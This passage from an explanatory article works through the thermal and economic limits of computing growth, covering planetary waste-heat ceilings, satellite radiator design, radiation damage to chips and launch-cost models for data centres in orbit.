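years. The logarithm comes to about 10. At 1 percent growth the limit is therefore 1,000 years away, at 3 percent it is 333 years away, and at 15 percent it is only 67 years away, in the early 2090s.

The 15 percent is the recent growth rate of data-centre power, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy the world uses. By their own figures, computing used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) takes the starting demand to be that of data centres alone, which is a natural assumption, but the model starts from the world's total energy use.

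Starting from data centres alone greatly changes what happens in those 67 years. The table shows how many years it takes to reach four levels of added heat, first if all human energy use grows from 2 × 10¹³ watts and then if only data centres grow, from 55 gigawatts.

| Added heat | All energy, 1% a year | All energy, 3% | All energy, 15% | Data centres only, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight (1.2 × 10¹⁵ W) | 410 | 140 | 27 | 67 |
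| Runaway greenhouse (3 × 10¹⁶ W) | 730 | 240 | 49 | 88 |
| Equal to absorbed sunlight (1.2 × 10¹⁷ W) | 870 | 290 | 58 | 97 |
| Kelvin Limit (4.3 × 10¹⁷ W) | 1,000 | 330 | 67 | 106 |

After 67 years of 15 percent annual growth, data centres alone would add about one percent to the heat Earth receives from the Sun. That would be a serious climate problem, but the surface would still be far below boiling.

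The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the physics. The Kelvin Limit requires about 14 times as much heat as the runaway greenhouse, but at 15 percent growth it comes only 18 years later. The value of 10 implies that the surface starts at 255 K, its temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real 288 K, and keeping τ fixed, would bring the date forward by less than five years. The DSHR post points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it reached 373 K. Using that lower temperature as the limit would bring the date forward by no more than a few decades at such growth.

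Heat would stop the growth before a shortage of fuel did. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holds 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, more than twenty million times the energy in all coal, oil, gas and uranium. That energy could supply 10¹⁷ watts for five million years. Their simulation of energy supply leaves out the climate and keeps demand growing until the deuterium runs out in 2200. By then, at 15 percent growth, the world would be using about 7 × 10²² watts from deuterium. To radiate that much power, the Earth's surface would have to be at about 7,000 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun.

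Other estimates differ mostly in the growth rate they assume. After a climate seminar in 2007, Chaisson worked out roughly how long new energy sources would take to heat the planet, according to Common Dreams (2009). Balbi and Lingam cite his article for the estimate that Earth would warm by about ten degrees in 350 years if energy trends continue, which fits the simple formula at 2 percent growth. *Limits to Clean Energy* gives about 450 years and mentions growth of 1 percent, but the formula gives about 700 years at a steady 1 percent, so that estimate must include some faster growth. Balbi and Lingam find that at 1 percent growth a planet would lose its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth, which on Earth was around 1800.

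According to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021), the astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams estimated that computing alone uses 2 × 10⁻⁷ as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight, and expected it to use as much as all of that sunlight in roughly a century. They called this a computational energy crisis and noted that any AI "singularity" would have to arrive before it. A five-million-fold increase in a century requires growth of about 15 percent a year, so their date and the Kelvin Limit depend on nearly the same growth rate. In a later post, *reversible*, Laughlin shortened the time to "within decades". For this to happen in 50 years, data centres would have to increase their power use by about 30 percent a year.

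More efficient chips have not slowed this growth. Laughlin's post *Bit operations* reports that supercomputers became about a thousand times more efficient in twenty years, while the combined speed of the ten fastest rose by a little less than ten thousand times, so their power use must have grown almost tenfold. If this trend continues, efficiency will reach the Landauer limit in about fifty years. After that, only reversible computing could deliver more operations for the same heat.

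None of these dates is a good forecast. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, uses a growth rate of 2.3 percent a year, or a factor of ten per century, and finds that the Earth would boil in just over 400 years. He presents this as proof that such growth can't last. He argues that fossil fuels made past growth possible and that growth has already been slowing for fifty years. Nachtrieb and Smith also list factors that could slow growth, such as rising electricity prices and a shortage of training data, but they conclude that collecting solar power in space is "the obvious next step". Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from it.

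Murphy's reading is more convincing for an economy that depends on human demand. World energy use has never grown 22,000-fold in one lifetime, and five years of data-centre statistics are weak evidence that it will. His argument is weaker for a system that pursues computation for its own sake and can build its own power stations, since an industrial explosion could bring growth well above 15 percent a year. In that case, the table's heat figures are more informative than its dates.

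### How long the oceans could absorb the heat

The oceans could delay the warming. They hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water at an average temperature of about 4 °C, and heating all of it to 100 °C would take roughly 5 × 10²⁶ joules. At its present rate, human power use would take more than 800,000 years to release that much heat, even if none of it escaped.

At 10¹⁷ watts, the oceans would reach 100 °C in about 170 years if they kept all the added heat. Some would escape, because the planet radiates more as it warms, but a moist atmosphere can radiate at most about 300 watts per square metre. Even at that rate, the oceans would reach 100 °C in about 250 years. At 10¹⁸ watts they would take 17 years, and the extra radiation would barely change that. Forum claims that AI would boil the oceans therefore depend on power use on this scale, at least two million times what data centres use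 now.

These times assume that the ocean is well mixed, which would require pumping cold water up from the depths. Without pumping, the heat would stay near the top, because warm water floats on cold water and the deep ocean takes about a thousand years to turn over. The upper 100 metres could then reach 100 °C in about four years at 10¹⁷ watts, or five months at 10¹⁸, ignoring evaporation.

Turning all the water into steam would take another 3 × 10²⁷ joules, or about a century at 10¹⁸ watts. The steam would raise the air pressure and therefore the boiling point, so the oceans would evaporate from the surface instead of bubbling throughout.

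### A builder with no use for air or water

If the builder didn't care whether anything on Earth survived, and had removed the oceans and the air, the whole surface could radiate heat at whatever temperature the machinery tolerates. It would radiate 5.6 × 10¹⁷ watts at 373 K, about as hot as ordinary silicon chips can run, and 3.7 × 10¹⁸ watts at 600 K.

Silicon chips would fail at 600 K, so heat pumps would have to move heat from the chips to the hotter radiators. With chips at 350 K and perfect pumps, 58 percent of the radiated heat would come from the chips and the rest from the work of pumping. The planet could still support about four times as much computing as it could at 373 K.

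The next table compares these ceilings with the gentler cases. Its last column assumes ideal chips that run at the Landauer limit and erase ten bits per FLOP.

| Case | Power (W) | FLOP/s with 2025 chips | FLOP/s at the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10³⁴ |
| Solar panels over the whole surface | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10³⁵ |
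| Added heat near the runaway threshold | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 × 10³⁶ |
| Bare Earth at 373 K | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5.6 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10³⁷ |
| Bare Earth at 600 K | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 × 10³¹ | 6.5 × 10³⁷ |

Sacrificing the biosphere would raise the limit about 20-fold at 373 K, and about 70-fold with present chips and 600 K radiators.

Even then, computers would cover very little of the ground. At 373 K each square metre can radiate 1,100 watts, so a 100-kilowatt rack needs 91 square metres of radiator but takes up less than one square metre of ground. More than 99 percent of the surface would be radiator, and adding more chips would not help because the surface could not radiate the extra heat.

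Sunlight alone could not bring the planet to these ceilings. A black, airless Earth would absorb an average of 340 watts per square metre, which it could radiate away at 278 K. A builder would run short of power before cooling unless extra power came from fusion or from collectors in space. The ocean's deuterium, if the builder extracted it first, could power the planet at 373 K for nearly 900,000 years. Any unused sunlight that the surface absorbed would take up part of the cooling capacity, so the radiators would need a coating that reflects visible light but emits infrared, like those on many spacecraft.

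Throwing all the water into space would take at least 9 × 10²⁸ joules, as much as a machine running at 10¹⁸ watts would use in 2,700 years. It would probably be easier to build a sealed roof over the oceans and put the radiators on top. The rest of the air would be less of an obstacle, because dry nitrogen and oxygen let most infrared light through.

Towers and fins would not greatly increase the heat the Earth could radiate, because they would absorb much of each other's radiation. Even a complete shell 100 kilometres above the ground would have only 3 percent more area than the Earth's surface. To double the area, the shell would have to be about 2,600 kilometres up, higher than most satellites orbit.

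## One computing satellite and its heat

A satellite isn't limited by the Earth's surface area, because its builders can unfold as much radiator as they can launch. But it has no air or water to carry its heat away. Some people say that space will cool computers by itself because it is so cold, while others say that cooling in orbit is hopeless because a vacuum insulates, as it does in a thermos flask. Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs* reports a similar criticism, that space traps heat inside objects.

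A vacuum stops conduction and convection but not radiation. A thermos flask keeps coffee hot partly because a mirror coating on its walls blocks radiation too, while a satellite can have a coating that emits heat well. The cold, dark sky helps only by sending almost no heat back. It doesn't make a warm surface radiate faster, so a satellite still needs a large radiator.

### The heat budget

Take a satellite whose computer uses 150 kilowatts, as much as one and a half of the racks described earlier. It flies 600 kilometres up in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and so keeps the satellite in sunlight almost all the time.

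Sunlight reaches the satellite at 1,361 watts per square metre. Solar cells with an efficiency of 22 percent turn about 300 of those watts into electricity, so the satellite needs about 500 square metres of panels, roughly two tennis courts, to generate 150 kilowatts. The panels reflect about a tenth of the 680 kilowatts of sunlight that hits them, and the 460 kilowatts that are neither reflected nor converted to electricity heat them. The panels are thin and radiate this heat from both faces, which keeps them at about 317 K (44 °C) without using the computer's cooling system.

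The chips turn their 150 kilowatts into heat too, which metal plates and a liquid coolant carry to a separate radiator. Suppose this radiator is a flat panel at 300 K with an emissivity of 0.9, meaning that it emits 90 percent as much as a black surface. Its two faces together emit

2 × 0.9 × 459 ≈ 830 watts per square metre of panel

so 150 kilowatts require about 180 square metres. A figure from the trade publication SatNews, which Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, repeats, is 13,000 square feet per megawatt. That also works out at about 830 watts per square metre.

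The real radiator has to be larger because it also absorbs heat. Infrared light from the Earth adds about 107 watts per square metre if the panel is perpendicular to the ground, where both faces receive it. Sunlight reflected by the Earth adds at most 18 watts per square metre if the panel's white paint absorbs only 9 percent of sunlight. Direct sunlight would add another 120 watts per square metre if the panel faced the Sun, but turning the panel edge-on avoids nearly all of it. An edge-on panel can therefore remove about 700 watts per square metre from the computer, so the satellite needs about 215 square metres of panel, compared with about 260 if the panel faced the Sun.

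Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts these flows into one formula for the heat that a square metre of panel can remove:

2εσT⁴ − αS − αF(AS + σT_E⁴)

Here ε is the emissivity, α is the fraction of sunlight that the paint absorbs, S is the incoming sunlight, F is the share of a face's view that the Earth fills (about a quarter), A is the Earth's albedo and T_E is the temperature at which the Earth radiates. At 20 °C the formula gives 633 watts.

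The last term mistakenly applies the paint's 9 percent absorption to the Earth's infrared light. A surface absorbs infrared as readily as it emits it, so this paint would absorb 92 percent. The formula also counts the Earth's heat on only one face. Correcting both mistakes lowers the result to about 520 watts. However, Forethought assumes the panel faces the Sun. Turning it edge-on raises the corrected figure to about 645 watts, so the original estimate is still about right for a well-aimed radiator.

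### A sunlit plate can cool itself

A more general calculation shows why cooling isn't hopeless. Imagine a flat black plate at the Earth's distance from the Sun, with one face towards the Sun. It absorbs S watts per square metre on that face and radiates from both, so its temperature settles where

S = 2σT⁴

With S at 1,361 watts, T is 331 K, or 58 °C. Covering the plate with solar cells and fixing the computer to its back doesn't change the average temperature, because all the energy that passes through the wires and chips still ends up as heat in the plate.

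The plate's size doesn't affect its temperature, because doubling its area doubles both the heat it absorbs and the heat it can radiate. The solid ball of computronium was harder to cool as it grew, because its heat increased faster than its surface area. A computer that runs on sunlight at this distance has enough surface to cool itself if it can spread the heat over its collectors, but a satellite with a nuclear reactor may not.

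The margin is narrow in low Earth orbit, where heat from the Earth would raise the plate to about 340 K. Forethought notes that modern AI chips slow down at around 83 to 85 °C (356 to 358 K) and usually run 15 to 25 degrees hotter than the liquid that cools them. If the plate replaced the liquid, the chips would be at 355 to 365 K, right at the limit. A separate radiator that stays edge-on to the Sun can be cooler.

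Some designers still want to combine the solar panels, processors and radiators in one sheet, because it saves mass. Sophia Space, a start-up in California, proposes thin tiles that collect sunlight on one side and shed the processors' heat from the other. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a similar design, a long row of panels in which copper cables carry 800 gigabits per second between neighbours half a metre apart. Google's researchers, who designed a more conventional satellite, also expect a combined design eventually. Both tile designs are mainly proposals, and neither has yet been demonstrated at high power in orbit.

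### Carrying the heat to the radiator

The plate calculation assumes that the heat is already spread out, but a chip releases it in one small spot. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts and has an area of about eight square centimetres. A radiator that sheds 830 watts per square metre would need about a thousand times that area to cool it.

Metal alone can't spread the heat that far without becoming heavy. If a radiator sheet of thickness t gives off q watts per square metre, the temperature falls between a coolant pipe and a point at distance L by about

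qL²/(2κt)

where κ is the thermal conductivity. For one millimetre of aluminium, the fall is about 20 degrees over 10 centimetres and about 80 degrees over 20 centimetres. The far part of the sheet would then be too cold to radiate much. Either the pipes have to be close together or the sheet has to be thicker.

Heat pipes can carry heat over short distances. They are sealed tubes in which a liquid evaporates at the warm end and condenses at the cool end, so they need no pump. For a 150-kilowatt computer, a pumped loop is the more obvious choice, but a small hole from a micrometeoroid could drain it, with nobody there to repair it. The coolant can also freeze when the computer is idle.

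Google proposed its system, Project Suncatcher, in 2025. In the design paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) choose heat pipes and radiators. They prefer passive parts because they are more reliable, and they leave the detailed cooling design for later work.

### How hot the radiator can be

The radiator area needed falls quickly as the radiator's temperature rises. The table is for a 150-kilowatt computer and uses the earlier assumptions: an emissivity of 0.9, a panel edge-on to the Sun, and 125 watts per square metre of absorbed heat.

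| Radiator temperature | Heat removed (W/m²) | Area for 150 kW (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 233 K (−40 °C) | 180 | 850 |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 700 | 215 |
| 333 K (60 °C) | 1,130 | 133 |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,410 | 107 |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 1,790 | 84 |

SpaceX's first AI satellite design, AI1, depends on a hot radiator. As presented in June 2026, the satellite had a wingspan of 70 metres and a computer that would use 150 kilowatts at its peak and 120 on average. According to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026), its liquid radiator measures 110 square metres, stays edge-on to the Sun and sheds about 1,400 watts per square metre. By the table, shedding that much heat would require an average surface temperature of about 350 K.

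Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C, well below the 77 °C that AI1 would need. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, claimed in January 2026 that AI chips are designed to work at 370 K (97 °C). If he is right, the June design has more than enough margin. If the chips have to slow down at 85 °C, the design has a temperature difference of only about eight degrees to move heat from the chip through a cold plate, a liquid and a panel.

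SpaceX may have reached a similar conclusion. Its *Starmind* page, named after the planned line of satellites, gives the June power figures, but *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (Hively, 2026) gives newer figures of up to 175 kilowatts on average and 1,700 square feet (158 square metres) of radiator. That is about 1,100 watts per square metre, which a surface at 332 K could shed. The power has risen by 46 percent and the radiator area by 44 percent, so most of the reduction in heat per square metre comes from designing for the average load instead of the peak.

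A heat pump could make the radiator hotter than the chips, but Forethought thinks it would be more trouble than it is worth.

### What a radiator weighs

The International Space Station's radiators reject about 70 kilowatts in total, and their large coolant loops have worked in orbit for decades. But they are very heavy, rejecting only about 13 watts per kilogram by Forethought's estimate. Forethought estimates that a modern radiator could reach 175 watts per kilogram, or 360 with a lighter panel and warmer coolant. To reject 150 kilowatts, a radiator using the Station's technology would weigh 11.5 tonnes, while Forethought's two designs would weigh 860 and 420 kilograms.

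The consultancy Forrester, however, argues in *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition* that heat could be the real bottleneck, because a satellite in a vacuum needs an enormous surface to radiate its heat, especially if it uses several megawatts. In the most pessimistic estimate that Forethought found, radiators make up as much as 60 percent of a satellite's mass.

Both sides use the same law of radiation but disagree about how much a finished square metre of radiator weighs, including its pipes, pumps, coolant, hinges and protection. Forethought's 175 watts per kilogram is about 13 times the Station's figure. Warmer coolant explains a factor of 2.5, because Forethought assumes the Station's ammonia leaves the radiators at about −40 °C, while its own design runs at 20 °C. The other factor of five has to come from lighter construction. Forethought assumes a carbon-fibre sheet 1.5 millimetres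 thick, which weighs 2.4 kilograms per square metre, and adds 50% for plumbing, for a total of 3.6 kilograms per square metre. The same comparison implies nearly 20 for the Station.

AI1 is possible only if its radiator is much lighter per square metre than the Station's. SpaceX claims 70 kilowatts per ton, so a satellite with a peak of 150 kilowatts would weigh about 2.1 tonnes. Its 110-square-metre radiator would weigh 400 kilograms at 3.6 kilograms per square metre, but would use up the entire 2.1 tonnes at the Station's weight per square metre.

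No one has flown a radiator this large that is as light as Forethought's. The nearest hardware is a set of carbon-composite radiators that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center built and tested on the ground, for which Forethought infers about 90 watts per kilogram. Forethought also allows a flat 50 percent for plumbing, with no separate allowance for the micrometeoroid shielding and redundant pumping loops that Quartz (2026) lists for AI1. It therefore seems reasonable to expect between 90 and 175 watts per kilogram from early satellites at moderate temperatures, which is far better than the Station but short of what Forethought hopes for later.

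SpaceX's existing communications satellites are some evidence against the most pessimistic views of cooling in orbit. Van Berkel estimates that a Starlink V2 mini collects 40 kilowatts and would need 19 square metres of two-sided radiator at 370 K, yet its radiators look two to three times smaller in pictures. He suggests that the solar panels may be less efficient than he assumed or that batteries store part of the power. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the satellite's power at only 28 kilowatts, which would explain part of the gap. Van Berkel considers passive cooling plausible at 100 kilowatts, but his calculation ignores absorbed heat, emissivity and the difficulty of moving heat to the radiator.

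Forrester's point about megawatts applies mainly to large single stations. A thousand separate satellites need the same amount of radiator per watt as one. But Starcloud, a start-up, plans to dock computing modules of about 40 megawatts to a central spine. Each module would need about 57,000 square metres of radiator at 300 K, and the coolant would have to travel hundreds of metres through wider and heavier pipes.

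### Can the whole satellite be light enough?

The radiator is not the heaviest part of the satellite. Forethought estimates that solar panels like those of the Starlink V3 produce 91 watts per kilogram, and that an optimised design would produce 189. The computer could be Kyber Galaxy, a rack of 72 AI chips that Nvidia designed with SpaceX. It weighs about half a tonne, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026). The table adds up the masses of these parts for a 150-kilowatt satellite with AI1's 110-square-metre radiator.

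| Part | Heavier estimate (kg) | Lighter estimate (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 1,650 | 790 |
| Radiator | 400 | 260 |
| Computer | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 2,550 | 1,550 |

The heavier total exceeds the 2.1 tonnes that SpaceX's figure implies, even before counting the frame, engines, propellant and laser links. The lighter total leaves nearly 600 kilograms for those items, so 70 kilowatts per ton is difficult but not absurd.

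*The Physics Challenges Holding Back Orbital Data Centers* (Griessel, 2026) reports that SpaceX, in its share filing of May 2026, aims for more than 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, with satellites as early as 2028. A 150-kilowatt satellite would then weigh less than 1.5 tonnes, below even the lighter total. This would require a very light radiator, as well as better panels or a lighter computer.

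### What has flown by December 2026

Computers have run AI models in orbit, but on far less power than AI1 would use. Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite, carried an H100 into orbit in 2025. *Space-CIM* (2026) describes the chip as the first H100 used in space and reports that it trained nanoGPT, a small language model. The satellite also answered queries with Gemma, Google's open model. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites in operation and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them, according to Forethought.

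Google built its first Suncatcher satellite with the company Planet. Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, announced its launch on 1 October 2026. It carries four of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and about one kilowatt of solar panels, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Four weeks later, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) reported the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links.

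These flights show that chips made for data centres can survive a launch and work in orbit for a while. They provide little evidence about cooling at scale, because a kilowatt is less than one percent of AI1's peak power and needs only about 1.4 square metres of radiator at 300 K.

The larger machines are still designs. SpaceX plans to launch two AI1 prototypes in early 2027. Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy on 1 December 2026 and says it takes up a third of the space of the ground version, but cautions that some of the products it announced are still in development. By then the US Federal Communications Commission had allowed SpaceX to deploy a million computing satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*), but that permission is not evidence that the cooling works.

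### Radiation damage

Radiation gradually damages chips by building up charge in their insulating layers, and a single particle can suddenly flip a bit. Van Berkel notes that radiation-resistant chips are slower than ordinary ones and several generations behind them. Companies that want to run AI in orbit therefore plan to use commercial chips with shielding and error correction.

Google tested a TPU's tolerance to radiation by putting it in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip behind 10 millimetres of aluminium would receive about 150 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year in the planned orbit, or 750 over a five-year mission. In the test, the chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads. The rest of one chip kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested.

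Sudden errors are more troublesome. The TPU produced about one silent error, a wrong result that nothing flagged, for every 17 rads, or about nine a year per chip at the expected dose. A chip that answered one query per second would get about one in three million wrong, which is probably acceptable. But a training run on 10,000 such chips would have about ten silent errors an hour, and any of them could spread through the model. The Google team says the effect on training needs more study.

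Memory errors too large for the built-in correction occurred about once every 44 rads, or three to four times a year per chip. Forethought expects only 0.01 to 0.1 such errors per chip per year. It also cites Google's rate of about one per ten million queries, or three a year at one query per second. Forethought's estimate is therefore too low if other chips behave like Google's.

Software can catch many errors. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends correcting memory continually, repeating critical calculations, saving progress often and checking that the outputs make sense. Repeating a calculation uses the same energy again, and the radiator has to shed that energy as additional heat.

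The radiation dose also depends heavily on altitude. At 800 kilometres it would be 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year, by Forethought's figures, and the memory could start to fail within one or two years. At 400 kilometres it would be about 50 rads a year. Shielding costs little compared with the chips. Ten millimetres of aluminium weigh 27 kilograms per square metre, so a box around a computer the size of Kyber Galaxy would weigh about 100 kilograms, and the satellite's structure could provide part of that.

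Radiation also wears out solar cells. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells lose 8 percent of their power each year, which leaves 66 percent after five years. The satellite in the example would need about 760 square metres of panels at launch, instead of 500, to provide 150 kilowatts at the end of its life. It could need less if some of its chips had failed by then.

### The heat that reaches the Earth

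From 600 kilometres up, the Earth covers about 30 percent of the sky, so a satellite that radiates evenly in all directions sends about 30 percent of its heat towards the Earth and the rest into deep space. For the 150-kilowatt computer, about 45 kilowatts goes towards the Earth.

The solar panels radiate another 460 kilowatts of heat from sunlight they absorb but don't convert to electricity. Including heat from the panels, the satellite sends about 180 kilowatts towards the Earth, or 1.2 joules for every joule the computer uses. In a dawn-dusk orbit, nearly all of this comes from sunlight that would have missed the planet. Flat panels edge-on to the Earth reduce the total to about one joule per joule of computing. That is not much less than the 1.5 joules that solar panels on bright ground add, and about a third of what nuclear power adds.

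A million such satellites would send about 1.8 × 10¹¹ watts towards the Earth, roughly one percent of the heat that people already release there. Infrared astronomers would detect the glow long before it noticeably affected the climate. But computers that released heat on the scale of the Earth's whole heat budget would still warm the planet from low orbit, so they would have to be much farther out. From geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, the Earth covers only 0.6 percent of the sky.

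## A gigawatt of computing in orbit and on the ground

Buyers of AI computing now measure the largest data centres in gigawatts. One gigawatt would take about 6,700 satellites like the 150-kilowatt one described above, and at present it would cost nearly three times as much in orbit as on the ground. The companies that want to build in orbit, mainly for cheap energy, expect launch prices to fall far enough to make orbit cheaper than the ground.

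### Sunlight without nights

A sun-synchronous orbit passes close to both poles. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly rotates its plane, and at the right tilt and altitude the plane turns exactly once a year, so the orbit keeps the same angle to the Sun. The dawn-dusk orbit described earlier, in which a satellite is almost always in sunlight, is sun-synchronous.

Forethought assumes that panels in this orbit average 95 percent of their full output, compared with 28 to 32 percent at a good site on the ground, where night, low sun and clouds reduce output. Sunlight is also about a third stronger above the atmosphere. A panel in orbit therefore yields a little over four times as much energy as one on the ground, in the middle of Forethought's range of three to five. *Energy Shortage Motivates Orbital Data Centers*, a note from the market-research firm ABI Research, gives five to eight times,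 which would fit a cloudier site.

Satellites in this orbit also need almost no batteries. Forethought assumes that a data centre on the ground powered only by solar panels needs 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries for each kilowatt of steady power, enough for several cloudy days. Those batteries cost $14,000, nearly three times as much as the panels. A gas turbine for bad weather removes most of that expense. The table compares the cost of supplying one kilowatt without interruption for five years. It uses Forethought's figures for panels like those of the Starlink V3, which weigh 17.6 kilograms per steady kilowatt and cost about $1,200 to make.

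| Power supply | Cost per steady kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Ground, solar and batteries | $20,300 |
| Ground, solar, batteries and gas turbine | $5,600 |
| Orbit, launch at $1,500/kg | $27,500 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $5,600 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $3,000 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $2,100 |

Solar power in orbit therefore matches the cheaper ground supply at about $250 per kilogram. This comparison favors orbit because it spreads the whole cost of the ground equipment over only five years. If the ground panels and turbine last 20 years and the batteries ten, five years of power cost about $1,900 before interest, and orbit matches that only at about $40 per kilogram.

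### Forethought's cost model

Forethought's model of a complete data centre avoids this problem by spreading the cost of ground buildings and power equipment over 20 years and writing off satellites after five. The model covers one gigawatt of computing for five years and assumes $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case.

| Case | Total ($ billion) | Everything except computing hardware ($ billion) |
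|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Ground, own solar panels and batteries | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Ground, own solar panels with gas backup | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | 30.3 | 4.7 |

On the ground, the costs in the last column are for power equipment, cooling, buildings, land and permits, plus five years of energy, staff and taxes. In orbit, they are for solar panels, radiators, the satellites' frames, launch, and replacements for satellites whose chips fail. Launch is the largest of the orbital costs.

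Computing hardware makes up about 70 percent of the cost of the cheapest ground option, so even free power and free launches could save only about 30 percent. Compared with that option, the $100 case saves 5 percent and the $50 case saves 18 percent. The two cases differ in more than launch price, because Forethought also assumes hardware 17 percent lighter than its ground equivalent in the $100 case and 54 percent lighter in the $50 case.

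A saving of 5 percent is well within the model's uncertainty. For example, radiators as heavy as those on the International Space Station would add $3.5 billion at $100 per kilogram, which would make orbit more expensive than the ground again.

### Where $100 per kilogram comes from

All these launch prices depend on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Its lower stage, the booster, returns to the launch site after a few minutes, while the upper stage, the ship, goes on to orbit. Forethought's figures put the cost of building a booster at $60 million and a ship at $30 million. If each booster flies b times and each ship s times, the cost of a launch, in thousands of dollars per kilogram, is

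(60/b + 30/s + f)/m

where f is the cost of fuel, ground work and repairs per flight in millions of dollars, and m is the payload in tonnes.

| Flights per booster | Flights per ship | Cost per flight ($ million) | Payload (tonnes) | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95 | 200 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | 41 | 180 | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 150 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.6 | 150 | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.9 | 150 | $19 |

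Reusing only the booster lowers the launch cost to about $230 per kilogram, so in Forethought's model orbit can't match the ground on cost until the ships are reused too. Beyond about 25 flights, more reuse saves little, and propellant and ground work keep the cost at about $13 per kilogram or more. SpaceX has flown one of its smaller Falcon boosters 33 times, and about 15 flights are typical, so 10 to 25 is a reasonable hope for Starship's booster. The ship is harder to reuse because it returns from orbit, moving much faster than the booster, and its underside heats to more than 1,400 °C.

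Starship made progress on this in late 2026. It first reached orbit in September, on its 14th flight. On 13 November it reached orbit again and released 26 Starlink satellites, as L.A. Times' *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after booster explosion foils unprecedented maneuver* (2026) describes. SpaceX tried to catch an upgraded version of the booster for the first time on that flight, but it fell into the Gulf of Mexico and exploded. The next day, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the ship after 14 orbits. International Business Times' *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits* reports that no one had caught a spacecraft returning from orbit before.

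SpaceX has now recovered both stages, though never from the same flight. All the earlier ships had ended up in the ocean, so the company had never prepared one for a second launch and could not estimate the cost of repairs from experience. Ten flights per ship is still an assumption, but it looks more plausible than it did when Forethought published its model in May, before any Starship had reached orbit.

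The table gives SpaceX's own costs, but other buyers would pay whatever SpaceX charges. According to ABI Research, SpaceX has raised its price for a payload that shares a rocket from $6,000 to $7,000 per kilogram, more than four times the $1,500 that Forethought gives as the present cost of reaching orbit. Forethought estimates that competitors are three to five years behind. New Glenn, the large rocket made by Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, carries 45 tonnes, and Blue Origin has shelved its work on reusing the upper stage. With no rival offering a fully reusable rocket, SpaceX would have little reason to pass its savings on to customers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, might then have cheap computing in orbit years before anyone else could buy it.

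### Chips that nobody can replace

A technician can replace a chip that fails on the ground, but a chip that fails in orbit is not replaced, so its share of the panels, radiators and launch cost is wasted. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the chips fail each year, which leaves 62 percent (0.91⁵) working after five years. To make up for the missing 38 percent, the model adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. It adds nothing for the chips because a ground operator would have to buy the same replacements. In the $100 case, this adds about $2.6 billion.

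The model's 9 percent annual failure rate comes from a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips that Meta used for training. Forethought reports that the cluster had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, which is equivalent to 17 percent of the chips per year. The 9 percent figure presumably counts only failures of the chips and their memory, leaving out parts such as cables and power supplies. Those parts would be just as hard to replace in orbit, although restarting a machine can clear some faults. If 17 percent of the computing capacity did fail each year, the $100 case would cost about $36.6 billion and would lose almost all of its advantage over computing on the ground.

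Chips in orbit would escape dust and humidity, but nobody has run enough of them there to measure a failure rate. SpaceX could replace entire satellites more cheaply as launch prices fell.

### Running models and training them

Failures matter more when training an AI model than when running one. Training uses nearly all of a data centre's chips in close coordination, so one failure can disrupt the whole job, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon*. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, involves answering many separate requests, so if a satellite fails, another can take over its requests.

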